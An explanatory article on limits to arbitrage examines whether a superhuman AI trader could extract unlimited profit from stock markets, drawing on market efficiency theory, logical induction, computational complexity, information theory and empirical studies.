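# Limits to Arbitrage: Whether Intelligence Alone Decides How Much Can Be Taken from Markets

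## The claim that a smarter trader could take unlimited profit

Limits to arbitrage are the costs, risks and constraints that stop traders from profiting from a mispricing they can see. A mispricing is a gap between the price of an asset, such as a company's shares, and the best estimate of its value. Economists use these limits to explain why wrong prices can last in markets full of well-paid professionals. The limits also matter for artificial intelligence, because people commonly assume that a system far more capable than any human trader could take unlimited profit from the stock market. That would mean trading profit depends only on intelligence, and the first company to build such a system could make its money by trading, with little need for customers. But if the limits bind even a brilliant trader, more intelligence stops increasing profit beyond some amount.

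### Who makes the claim

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who writes about the economic effects of AI, made a version of the claim in a short social media post. He wrote that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition". He inferred that the first laboratory to build one would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as it could, since this "Beats charging for API access", meaning selling use of the model over the internet.

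An AI-generated news article about Mollick's post, gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), calls the potential profit "virtually unlimited". Mollick's post only compares markets with other quick ways of earning money, and markets could be the best of these even if the available profit were limited. The article also says the AI would be kept secret because an announcement would attract regulators and imitators, and other traders would adapt. This reason weakens the claim of unlimited profit, because it implies that the AI's earnings depend on what other people know and do.

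Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed a looser form of the same confidence in the spring of 2019. According to Brian Merchant's report for the AI Now Institute on the business models of AI companies, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman at a live event how OpenAI planned to earn revenue. He replied that he had no idea, and that the company had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". When the audience laughed, Altman told them that he really did believe it. He did not mention trading, and a sufficiently capable system might have proposed starting a drug company or a restaurant chain instead. His remark and Mollick's both assume that enough intelligence turns into money more or less directly. Merchant notes that OpenAI's revenue has in fact come from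 selling software and access to its models.

A commenter in an online discussion guessed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make 2% a day by combining many sources of information and anticipating other traders' moves. Someone else found this believable for a small account but added that such returns get much harder at scale. The 2% figure is a conjecture with no trading record behind it, but anyone can work out what it implies.

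### What 2% a day implies

A year has about 252 trading days. A trader who earns 2% on each of them and reinvests all profits multiplies their money by 1.02²⁵², or about 147.

| Time elapsed | Growth factor | $1 million becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 147 | $147 million |
| 2 years | 21,600 | $21.6 billion |
| 3 years | 3.2 million | $3.2 trillion |
| 4 years | 467 million | $467 trillion |

The world's listed shares were worth $151.94 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the World Federation of Exchanges' *New WFE Data* (2026), and $161.1 trillion by June 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global markets add $4.1 trillion on AI boom despite Middle East war* (2026). At 2% a day, the account would pass the June figure on about the 955th trading day, late in the fourth year, and would reach nearly three times that figure by the end of the year.

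The choice of total makes little difference to how long this would take. SIFMA, a trade association of the American securities industry, puts the total at $157.8 trillion for the end of 2025, according to Sözcü's *14 yıllık küresel borsa yarışı*. At 2% a day money doubles every 35 trading days, so even if adding bonds, land and houses made the total four times as large, the trader would reach it only 70 trading days later. The daily rate matters much more. At 0.1% a day, or about 29% a year, $1 million would take some 75 years to reach the June figure.

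The comparison even overstates how much the agent could take. A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares. As Sözcü points out, the worldwide total is a valuation, not the amount of cash that has gone into the market. Nobody could sell all those shares at the latest price.

A constant rate of return therefore cannot continue however large the account becomes. The daily return may shrink as the account grows, the agent may find no use for profits beyond some sum, or the people on the losing side of its trades may stop trading. The calculation does not show which of these happens, or when. It also does not rule out the $21.6 billion account reached after two years, which is only about 0.013% of the value of world equities.

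### The vocabulary of trading

The price of a share is the price at which it last traded. At any moment, traders offer only a limited number of shares at or slightly above that price, so a buyer who wants more has to pay more. Economists call this effect price impact.

Suppose a share costs $100, a trader has good grounds to expect a price of $103 in a month, and shares of similar risk return 1% a month on average. Her edge, which is the trade's expected return before costs beyond the usual return for its risk, is 2%. In *Machine Learning Won't Crack the Stock Market*, Vasant Dhar draws on two decades of running investment programs based on machine learning to reject the popular image of an AI that will "crack the code" of the markets. He does not believe there is a code, only a constant search for an edge, in which a machine recognizes when to take risk and how much. This matters for the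 claim of unlimited profit because an edge, unlike a code, can disappear, and the trader must then find another.

Alpha is the part of a return left after removing the returns to market and style exposures. If a fund whose holdings tended to move one for one with the market gained 15% in a year when the market gained 12%, and its preference for fast-growing companies accounted for 2 percentage points, its alpha was 1%. Edge concerns the expected result of a trade, while alpha describes a past record, so a lucky trader can show alpha for some years without having an edge. Large profits can also contain no alpha. The World Economic Forum's *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?* (2015) reports that some people think even Warren Buffett has not really outperformed the market. An AI that held technology shares through a boom would likewise look brilliant without producing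 alpha.

In textbooks, arbitrage is a riskless profit from price differences that needs no capital. If the same share sells for $50.00 on one exchange and $50.10 on another, a trader buys on the first, sells on the second and keeps ten cents, using the buyer's money to pay the seller. Traders usually use the word more loosely, for a risky trade against a mispricing. They buy a share that looks cheap, perhaps sell a similar one that looks expensive, and wait for the gap to close, though it may widen first.

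A trader who thinks a price is too high can bet on its fall by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and later buying one back to return to the lender. If she sells at $100 and the price drops to $70, she gains $30, less the fee for the loan. If it climbs to $250, she loses $150. A buyer can lose no more than the purchase price, but a short seller's possible loss has no upper limit, so correcting an overpriced share is riskier than correcting an underpriced one.

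Every trade also needs someone on the other side. An informed trader acts on information or analysis that the price does not yet reflect. A noise trader buys or sells for reasons unrelated to information about value, such as selling shares to pay for a house or buying a stock because a friend recommended it. Noise traders are not necessarily foolish, but their orders can push prices away from value, and their losses are one source of informed traders' gains.

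### Efficient with respect to what?

Whether a trader can have an edge depends on how much information prices already reflect. A market is efficient with respect to a body of information if prices reflect it, so that trading on it earns no excess return. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out three forms of market efficiency in 1970, each defined by a different body of information.

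In the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis, prices reflect all past prices, so a trader who studies charts for patterns earns no excess return. The semi-strong form adds all other public information, such as company accounts, news and official statistics, so careful reading of annual reports brings no excess return either. The strong form also includes private information, so even a director who knew of an unannounced merger could not profit from the knowledge. Fama did not regard the strong form as an exact description of real markets. If it were, laws against insider trading would be largely unnecessary.

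Calling a market efficient, then, means little without specifying which information its prices reflect. Someone who believes AI could be very profitable can still accept that markets are efficient in the first two forms. An AI system might use private health data to work out which patients were in a drug trial and how they were faring. It could then trade on the outcome before the drug company published anything, even if prices reflected all public information throughout. But the profit would come from the data, and an equally clever system without access to it would earn nothing from the trial.

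Fama's scheme does not settle whether prices "reflect" public accounts when they reflect only what existing analysts have learned from them. Two traders may read the same accounts, and one may draw a conclusion that the other cannot. A market might therefore be efficient with respect to public information as today's professionals understand it, and still leave profit for a trader who understands it better. Much of the claim's plausibility comes from this possibility.

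If every trader becomes equally good at reading the market, the argument for unlimited profit supports the opposite forecast. The World Economic Forum essay describes a "financial singularity", an imagined state in which so many smart people and smarter computers have studied the market that every asset is priced correctly. Alpha, or returns above the market's, would then vanish for everyone, including the computers. Alpha depends on a lead over other traders, so an AI that was superhuman but common could have no edge.

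### Three questions and one argument

The claim combines three questions that can have different answers: whether a smarter trader can beat the market on average, whether it can earn very large sums, and whether it can earn without limit.

A variation on the earlier example shows that an agent can beat the market without its income growing indefinitely. In this version, the agent makes 2% a day on at most $100 million, and any further money lies idle because the strategy cannot absorb it. This limit is the strategy's capacity, the sum it can manage before price impact uses up its edge. Starting with $1 million, the agent reaches the ceiling in 233 trading days. From then on it earns $2 million a day, about $504 million a year, and at the end of the fourth year it has roughly $1.65 billion instead of $467 trillion. The agent still beats the market by a huge margin on the money it invests and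 makes its owners very rich, but its income stops growing within the first year and stays flat for as long as the ceiling remains at $100 million.

Mollick's post depends only on whether a smarter trader could make very large sums. Altman's promise to investors requires less, since an ordinary business can generate a return. The compounding 2% and phrases like "virtually unlimited" require profit without limit. Only that would count as exploiting a market in the strict sense, in which gains can grow without bound while possible losses stay bounded. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If a fund beats an index for a year, that is some evidence about average returns, but it doesn't show what the fund could do with a thousand times the money.

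The best case for the unlimited version rests on four premises.

1. Mispricings exist: at any time, many prices differ from the best estimate of value that the evidence supports. (See "What better analysis of the same data is worth".)
2. A smarter agent finds more of them than its rivals do, and goes on finding new ones as the old ones disappear. (See "What better analysis of the same data is worth" and "Information that analysis cannot supply".)
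3. Finding a mispricing is enough to profit from it. (See "Trading costs, barriers to access and speed" and "Capital, and the risk that a mispricing grows".)
4. Profit compounds: the agent can reinvest what it earns at the same rate. (See "Where trading profit comes from and why it stops growing with size" and "How other traders respond".)

If all four hold, the agent's wealth grows exponentially, at a rate that its intelligence sets.

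Some mispricing must remain in markets because research costs money. If prices were always right, traders could not recover that cost and would stop doing research, and nothing would then keep prices right. But this is no reason to think that the amount of mispricing is large.

Two arguments support the idea that the agent would be better at finding mispricings. The first is that it can do more analysis. A hedge fund cannot double the thinking of its analysts overnight, but the owner of an AI system can run more copies of it wherever there is hardware, and so search more companies at once. The second is that its understanding may be different in kind. This argument draws on *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), which the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier wrote for the central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole. Economists have long studied asymmetric information,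 where one party knows a fact that the other lacks but both describe the world in the same terms. Brunnermeier adds what he calls asymmetric understanding, where one party can reliably anticipate how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong.

Brunnermeier uses a game of Go as an illustration. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played a thirty-seventh move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, but that later helped it win. Brunnermeier argues that AI agents could become similarly hard for human traders to understand. They learn human habits from vast amounts of text, and practising against themselves can lead them to strategies that no human has demonstrated. When a price jumps, human traders try to work out what the buyer knew, which requires some idea of how a buyer's information turns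 into orders. They can't do this if the buyer is inscrutable, and Brunnermeier concludes that the case for market efficiency, especially in its strong form, loses its foundation.

Brunnermeier presents an agent that can read its counterparties, while they cannot read it, as an extreme scenario to prepare for. Such an agent is a very strong candidate for a lasting edge, but he does not infer unlimited profit from it. He grants that people keep local and private knowledge that no training data contain. In his own example, the advantage was temporary and disappeared once the commentators had understood the logic of the move. He also thinks that less sophisticated participants, from whom the agents would hope to profit, might leave a market full of such agents.

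The 2% calculation shows that the premise about compounding is false if it has no upper limit, because no account can keep growing at a fixed rate far above the growth rate of everything there is to buy. A defender can still claim that profit compounds up to some very large sum, and the dispute would then be about how large that sum is.

The premise that finding a mispricing is enough to profit from it looks the most harmless of the four, in large part because "arbitrage" has two meanings. In the textbook sense, the premise is true by definition, since the trade needs no capital and carries no risk, and anyone who sees the opportunity can take it. But most mispricings that a clever analyst might discover don't offer this kind of arbitrage. To profit from one of them, she needs money, a willing counterparty and perhaps a lender of shares, and she has to hold the position until the price moves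 to what she thinks is the right level.

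## What better analysis of the same data is worth

A trader who analyzes the same data better can expect to profit from a price that seems fair to others. Suppose a share trades at $100. After reading the company's accounts, a competent analyst estimates a 60% chance that the price will rise to $105 and a 40% chance that it will fall to $92.50. His expected gain from buying is 0.6 × $5 − 0.4 × $7.50 = $0, so he has no reason to trade. A better analyst reads the same accounts and correctly puts the chance of a rise at 70%. Her expected gain is 0.7 × $5 − 0.3 × $7.50 = $1.25 a share.

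### Efficiency relative to a trader

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, based a general definition of efficiency on this kind of comparison. In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, he calls an agent efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict. The agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led you to expect this and correct the estimate.

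Yudkowsky's main present-day example of efficiency is the short-term prices of heavily traded shares. These prices often turn out to be wrong, sometimes badly, yet he thinks anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead is mistaken. But efficiency is always relative to someone. Prices that are efficient relative to an amateur may contain errors that a hedge fund can predict, and Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might predict price trends that no human fund manager could.

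A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, while efficiency relative to people requires a system to be at least as good in every way. A trading agent could well be uneven in this way. It might have an edge in companies whose value depends on thousands of pages of contracts, while other prices remained efficient relative to it. It would also have to beat the market price, which is harder than beating any one trader because the price combines the analysis of many.

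*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) considers resources such as time and memory, which are easier to measure than intelligence. It calls a market efficient with respect to given resources if no strategy using those resources can make a profit. In its model, strategies look back over a fixed number of past observations, and their trades affect the market. The best strategies with a short memory can change the market so that a strategy with a longer memory earns more than it could have earned at the start. Hasanhodzic and colleagues suggest that this way in which weaker traders can create profit for a stronger one could help explain the technological arms race among quantitative trading firms.

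### A formal definition of exploitation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed a precise version of relative efficiency while addressing the different problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about the world, such as how an unseen coin landed, from uncertainty about logic, such as the 87,653rd digit of π, which someone can find by calculating, without observing anything. Its theory deals only with uncertainty that calculation can reduce, so it isolates the part of trading that depends on analysis.

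"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day the reasoner publishes prices, and traders buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved statements.

Until deduction settles a statement, nobody can be sure what shares in it are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every "plausible world", meaning every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what deduction has established so far. Let V(n, w) be the value, in world w, of everything the trader has bought and sold up to day n, including cash. The trader exploits the market if both of these conditions hold:

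- there is some number L such that V(n, w) is never below −L, on any day or in any world plausible on that day;
- there is no number U such that V(n, w) always stays below U.

In their example, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the proof arrives on day 10. Before then, the trader could in principle lose everything she has paid, which is at most $5. From day 10 onwards, every share is certainly worth $1, so she has gained 50 cents for each day of trading. Her profit is $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000, and it keeps growing.

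A trader can also exploit the market without knowing which statements are true. Suppose at least one of two statements must be true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either statement.

This definition requires total gains that never stop growing, but they need not be large or compound. A trader who earned one cent a year forever at bounded risk would exploit the market, while one who made $10 trillion and then never gained anything more would not.

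### A market that no ordinary computer can exploit

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to compute the trader's orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and use it as a rough boundary between practical and impractical calculations. The main theorem is that, for any process of deduction, some algorithm produces prices that satisfy the criterion.

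Roughly, the proof works by setting prices at which traders would neither buy nor sell. Each trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so a trader that would buy a share at 30 cents and sell it at 60 would do neither at some price in between. The algorithm works through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding more of them each day to a single "supertrader" that combines their orders, and looks for prices at which the supertrader would not trade.

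The theorem does not protect the market against traders with more computing power. If no polynomial-time method can predict certain distant digits of π, the market price of the statement "this digit is a 7" will settle at about 10 cents, since about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who could calculate the digits would buy the shares that will pay $1 and sell the others. If one digit in a group of ten is a 7, she gains 90 cents on that share and 10 cents on each of the other nine, or $1.80. If she waits for each bet to settle before making the next, her possible loss stays below $1 while her gains grow without limit.

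The exact limit on the traders' computing time is a matter of choice. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, describes polynomial time as "not crucial to the definition". A stricter limit gives a market that is quicker to compute but "dumber", as Garrabrant and colleagues put it, and a looser limit gives a smarter market that is slower to compute. Wherever the limit is set, the criterion offers no protection against traders who exceed it.

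In this setting, whether a trader can exploit the market does depend on her computing power. But the setting leaves out two important features of real markets, price impact and limited funds. The reasoner that sets the prices has to buy and sell at them, so the thousandth share costs as much as the first. The reasoner also never runs out of money to pay out on winning shares. In a real market, the trader who bought "1+1=2" at 50 cents would soon push the price towards $1 or bankrupt whoever kept selling to her.

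The theorem also gives no useful estimate of how much money a trader could make. Its guarantees apply in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "poor convergence bounds", meaning that prices may take an extremely long time to become good. Until then, even polynomial-time traders could win large finite sums from a market they cannot exploit in the formal sense.

### Whether traders could ever find every pattern

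Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues that real markets will always contain undiscovered patterns, because finding them all is too hard for any computer. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. For example, a computer can easily check whether a proposed route visits every European capital within a week, but finding such a route may take far longer. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same, though most computer scientists believe they are not.

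Maymin's argument concerns weak-form efficiency, under which past prices do not help a trader to earn excess returns. It has four steps.

1. A trading rule looks at whether a share rose or fell on each of the last t days, then decides whether to hold it. Checking how a rule would have performed takes one pass through the price history.
2. For a single share, finding the best rule is also easy, although the number of rules is enormous. With a ten-day window there are 1,024 patterns and about 10³⁰⁸ rules. But a trader can take each pattern separately, add up the returns that followed it, and hold the share after that pattern only if the total is positive.
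3. With many shares and a limited budget, the trader must choose a combination of purchases that she can afford and that earns more than some target. This is the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with items of different sizes and values. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would also solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time.
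4. If P = NP, traders could quickly find all the profitable rules and trade on them until they stopped working. If not, the search eventually becomes too large for all the world's computers as price histories grow, and some profitable rules remain undiscovered.

The last step also requires traders to use longer windows as more data accumulate. Otherwise the list of possible patterns stops growing.

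Maymin also argues the converse, that an efficient market could solve hard problems. He translates each clause of a logical formula into an order. The clause "a or b or not c", for example, becomes an order to buy share A, buy share B or sell share C, in which the first trade to go through cancels the other two. If some combination of trades would fill all the orders at a profit, traders in an efficient market should find it, and the completed trades would reveal the solution to the formula. Exchanges did not offer such orders across different shares when he wrote, but he thought they might in a few decades.

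His argument would support the premise that mispricings exist and imply that they never run out. But readers of Quantum Pontiff's *Efficient markets and P vs. NP*, a blog post about the paper, found a serious problem with the second half. One pointed out that the same method would "program" a market to solve problems of any difficulty, since it only offers a reward for a solution. Traders may still fail to find one. Another reader proposed a security that pays out when a given computer program stops running. No general method can determine whether programs will stop, so a market that priced all such securities correctly would be impossible even if P = NP.

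The first half has a different weakness, which is that Maymin searches for rules that worked on past data, whereas a trader needs rules that will work in future. *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (Timmermann and Granger, 2002) notes that tests of market efficiency depend on finding profitable opportunities in "real time", and that stable patterns tend to disappear once many investors discover them. Among 10³⁰⁸ rules, a vast number will fit the past by accident. Maymin tries to rule out such luck by setting a high profit target, but he grants that under some models of the market even the best possible rule would miss it. In that case, the difficulty of the search does not indicate how much money is available.

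Maymin offers some evidence from momentum trading, the strategy of buying shares that have recently done well and selling those that have done badly. It returned −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the number of monthly share records in a standard database grew from 125,000 to about 1.75 million. The returns rose with the amount of data, as he predicted. But there are only three periods, the first includes the Great Depression, and many other things changed between them. Maymin presents the figures only as an illustration.

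He also considers the weaker definition of efficiency that many economists prefer, under which traders search until searching further would cost more than they expect to gain. He replies that students and hobbyists search for free. This reply is hard to reconcile with his own argument, since no number of hobbyists could complete a search that is too large for every computer on earth.

*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) argues that Maymin asks the wrong question, because finding good moments to trade is less important than working out whether the market will get from its current state to some later one. The paper claims to prove that this second problem is PSPACE-complete in general, which would make it at least as hard as anything in NP. Yet it concludes, nearly opposite to Maymin, that markets are efficient in practice because traders cannot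 do enough computation to extract useful information from past prices.

The two conclusions differ mainly because they use different standards of efficiency. If a profitable pattern exists but no trader can find it, Maymin calls the market inefficient. In Yudkowsky's sense, the same market is efficient relative to everyone trading in it, though a stronger agent might still profit. But if that agent had to try every combination, its advantage would be small. Each additional item in a knapsack problem doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more items in the same time. To do much better, the agent would need cleverer search methods or problems that are easier than the worst case.

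Marginal Revolution's *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) reproduces the abstract of Maymin's sequel, which concludes that markets can be efficient or competitive but not both. This conclusion relies on his earlier proof, so it is open to the same objections.

### When better solvers trade against worse ones

A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence that analysis can be profitable even when everyone has the same data. In *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity* (2018), Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues gave participants shares in 10 or 12 securities, each representing an item in a knapsack problem. A security paid $1 if its item belonged to the best selection and nothing otherwise. All participants knew the size and value of every item and the capacity of the bag, and could try out solutions on a computer while they traded.

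Market prices reflected poor solutions, and the average participant's valuations were more accurate than those prices. Participants who came closer to the right answer earned more from trading. Prices were less accurate when the problem was computationally harder, but not when there were just more possible selections. Bossaerts and colleagues contrast these results with earlier experiments in which each participant held a different piece of information and finding the correct value required only adding the pieces together. Those markets combined the information so well that participants refused to pay for it.

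The experiment supports the premises that mispricings exist and that a better analyst finds more of them. It also made profiting from them unusually easy. Each security lasted for a single period and then paid its true value, so a participant who had solved the problem did not have to wait for others to agree. Real shares have no set date on which their true value is revealed. Even in the laboratory, the solvers lost some of their advantage because other participants improved their own solutions when they saw heavy trading in low-priced securities.

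### The value of an upgrade

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models this leakage and calculates what extra computing power is worth to an investor. In the model, every investor sees a public record of past prices, payouts and economic indicators, and also has an imperfect private clue about the asset. Investors with more capable algorithms can extract more from the public record, but when they trade on what they find, some of that information enters the price, where others can learn it without doing the analysis themselves.

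For a version of the model with normally distributed quantities and correct forecasts, Shimao derives this formula:

**Value of extra computation = (1/γ) × I(payoff; M | p, s, F)**

- γ is the investor's risk aversion. A more cautious investor takes a smaller position on the same forecast, and so gains less from improving it.
- The payoff is what the asset will pay at the end of the period.
- M is the additional public history that the advanced algorithm can process.
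- p is the current price, s is the investor's own private signal, and F is what a simpler algorithm can extract from the public record.
- I is mutual information, which measures how much learning M reduces uncertainty about the payoff. The vertical bar means that the investor already knows p, s and F.

If the quantities are normally distributed, I is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the payoff's variance before learning M to its variance afterwards. Suppose γ is 2 and the extra analysis reduces the variance from 1.00 to 0.80. The analysis is then worth ½ × ½ × ln(1.25), or about 0.056 in the model's units of money. If competitors' trades have already put most of this analysis into the price, doing it independently might reduce the remaining variance by only 5%, and it would be worth about 0.013.

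In Shimao's analytic example, the value of upgrading to advanced AI falls by 56%, from 0.0233 to 0.0102, as other investors adopt it too. In his simulated markets, where neural networks learned to forecast from market data and then traded, the value fell by about 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119.

These percentages come from models and are not forecasts for real markets. The neural results average only three training runs, each measured after six rounds of retraining, and some of the networks' behavior kept changing when they received fresh data. The finding that wider adoption reduces the value of an upgrade is more credible than the exact size of the reduction, because the effect appears in both kinds of model and has a clear cause.

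Shimao also found a related pattern in real data. He used a simple statistical model and a more sophisticated one to predict the quarterly earnings of American companies, then gave both models current market information, including the share price. Across 58,807 forecasts, adding this information reduced the simple model's error by 0.60% and the sophisticated model's by 0.14%. This fits the idea that people who cannot do the analysis themselves can get it from prices, although it does not test whether trading on either model's forecasts would be profitable.

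A single secret AI of the kind Mollick imagined would not face competitors with the same abilities, but its own trades could still reduce the higher value. Shimao's formula calculates the value for an investor too small to affect the price. An AI that traded on a large scale would move the price toward its own analysis, and so earn less from further trades. The formula also makes the value grow without limit as risk aversion approaches zero, but only because the model lets an investor who is indifferent to risk buy any amount at the current price.

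For an investor with a given level of risk aversion, the formula implies a ceiling on the value of analysis. The payoff in Shimao's model includes a random shock unrelated to the public record or to anyone's private clue, so even a perfect analyst cannot predict it. If the shock has a variance of 0.64 in the example above, perfect analysis of the public record is worth at most ½ × ½ × ln(1/0.64), or about 0.112, only twice the value of the upgrade that reduced the variance to 0.80.

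## Information that analysis cannot supply

The random shock in Shimao's model stands for everything about an asset's payoff that the available data do not reveal. Suppose a trader wants to know whether two companies are negotiating a merger. If every document, price and statistic she can see would look the same either way, she cannot find out by reasoning, however well she reasons. This is an example of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which states that nothing computed from a set of data can contain more information about an outcome than the data themselves.

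Sometimes the missing facts exist, but other people keep them private. The directors of the two companies, for example, know whether they are negotiating. A clever agent may be able to infer such facts, because secrets often leave traces. If the directors have begun flying to the same city for talks, a good analyst may notice the trips in flight records. Without those records or some other trace, she can't tell any better than anyone else whether the companies are negotiating.

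Other outcomes do not exist yet, such as the verdict of a jury that has not heard the evidence, or depend on so many small causes that nobody could predict them in practice. A trader can still profit from such events if her estimate of the odds is more accurate than the one implied by the market price. But if all existing evidence supports a 60% chance that a drug will be approved, and the price already implies 60%, even a far more intelligent trader has no edge.

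A pattern can also be real but too faint to tell apart from luck. Suppose a share earns 1% a year more than others of similar risk, while the part of its return specific to it typically swings by 30% a year. An analyst would need about 3,600 years of returns, more than any share has, for the average extra return to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

### What a bit of information is worth

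Information theorists measure information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if one was more likely. In 1956, John Kelly showed how much a gambler could earn from each bit. *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (Barron and Cover, 1988) extended his result from betting on horses to a general stock market.

In their model, an investor divides her money among shares at the start of each period, without borrowing or short selling, and reinvests everything at the end. She chooses the division that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. If the periods are independent and all have the same probabilities, this gives her the highest possible growth rate in the long run. Now suppose she also sees some side information before each period. It could be world news, the behavior of a related market or, in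 an example from Erkip and Cover (1998), inside information about some of the companies. Barron and Cover proved that

**0 ≤ W(X | Y) − W(X) ≤ I(X; Y)**

- X is the set of returns on the shares, and Y is the side information.
- W(X) is the investor's best growth rate without Y, in doublings per period, and W(X | Y) is her best growth rate with it.
- I(X; Y) is the mutual information between the two, in bits. It is the same measure that appears in Shimao's formula.

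One extra bit of information per period can therefore add at most one doubling of the investor's wealth per period, and it may add much less. In one of Barron and Cover's examples, the first of two shares always keeps its value, while the second falls to either a half or three quarters of its value with equal probability. Knowing in advance which fall will happen gives the investor a full bit of information but earns her nothing, because she would not buy the second share in either case.

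In Kelly's bets, information earns as much as the theorem allows. Suppose a gambler bets repeatedly at even money on events that look like coin tosses to everyone else, and she is right with probability p. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, her wealth grows on average by p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f) doublings per bet. This is highest when f = 2p − 1, where it equals 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the number of bits of information she has about each event.

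| How often she is right | Share of wealth she stakes | Bits per bet | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double her money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 | 0.02% | about 3,470 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 | 0.5% | about 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 2.0% | about 34 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

For small advantages, the growth rate of a gambler's money rises with the square of her advantage. A gambler who is right 55% of the time has five times the advantage of one who is right 51% of the time, so her money grows about 25 times as fast.

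### A limit on growth, with no limit on wealth

The theorem limits only the rate at which the gambler's wealth grows. With b bits of information per bet, her wealth will have doubled about nb times after n bets, so it can grow without limit if she can keep betting. She could reach the earlier conjecture's 2% a day with one bet a day at a 60% hit rate, or with 99 successive bets a day at 51%. Either way, she needs less than 0.03 bits of information a day. The theorem therefore does not refute the claim of unlimited profit. It implies only that the agent must keep finding new information, and the amount can be tiny.

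As in the theory of logical induction, the unlimited growth also depends on someone always accepting a bet of any size at the same odds. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* describes a different kind of market, in which a sponsor pays for an automated market maker that follows a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader's expected profit in this market equals her information multiplied by a fixed price per bit. At $1,000 a bit, a trader who is right 55% of the time about a question that the market puts at 50% expects to earn about $7.20. She expects the same sum whether she owns $1,000 or $1 billion, so her profits do not compound.

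Kelly's gambler must also know how often she is right. Barron and Cover proved that mistaken beliefs reduce an investor's growth rate by at most a measure of how far her probabilities are from the true ones. With Kelly's bets, the reduction equals this maximum. If the gambler is right 51% of the time but believes the figure is 55%, she stakes 10% of her wealth on each bet instead of 2%. Her wealth then shrinks by about 0.3% per bet, even though she has an edge.

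A trader needs about 10,000 bets to distinguish a 51% hit rate from luck at two standard errors. At one bet per trading day, that takes 40 years. Barron and Cover show that if the probabilities in a market never change and an investor's estimates of them converge on the truth, she eventually achieves the same growth rate as one who knew them all along. But real markets change, and a trader has only decades of data about thousands of shares.

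### The statistical limit of arbitrage

Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024), in *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, calculate how much this shortage of data lowers a portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the riskless rate divided by the volatility of that return. At a volatility of 10% a year, a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 means the portfolio beats the riskless rate by 7% a year on average.

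In their model, each share's return consists of its alpha, a return for its exposure to common factors such as the market, and random noise. A trader can remove the factors by buying some shares and short selling others. The profit that remains depends on knowing which shares have positive alphas and which have negative ones. In a large market, the highest Sharpe ratios she can reach are approximately:

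- **If she knows the alphas:** √Σ(αᵢ/σᵢ)²
- **If she has to estimate them:** √Σ(aᵢ/σᵢ)²

Here αᵢ is the true alpha of share i, σᵢ is the volatility of its noise, and aᵢ is the best possible estimate of its alpha from past returns. Da and colleagues call the first ratio infeasible and the second feasible. Their proof doesn't limit the trader's intelligence or computing power, so the second ratio is the maximum for any factor-free strategy based on past returns, including any that a superhuman agent might invent.

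The gap is widest when alphas are weak and rare. In one of their examples, 100 of 1,000 shares have an alpha, positive or negative, and each of the 100 would give a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 by itself. A trader who knew which 100 shares had an alpha could combine them into a portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of about 4.4. A trader who has to find them from 20 years of data achieves only 17% of that, or about 0.75.

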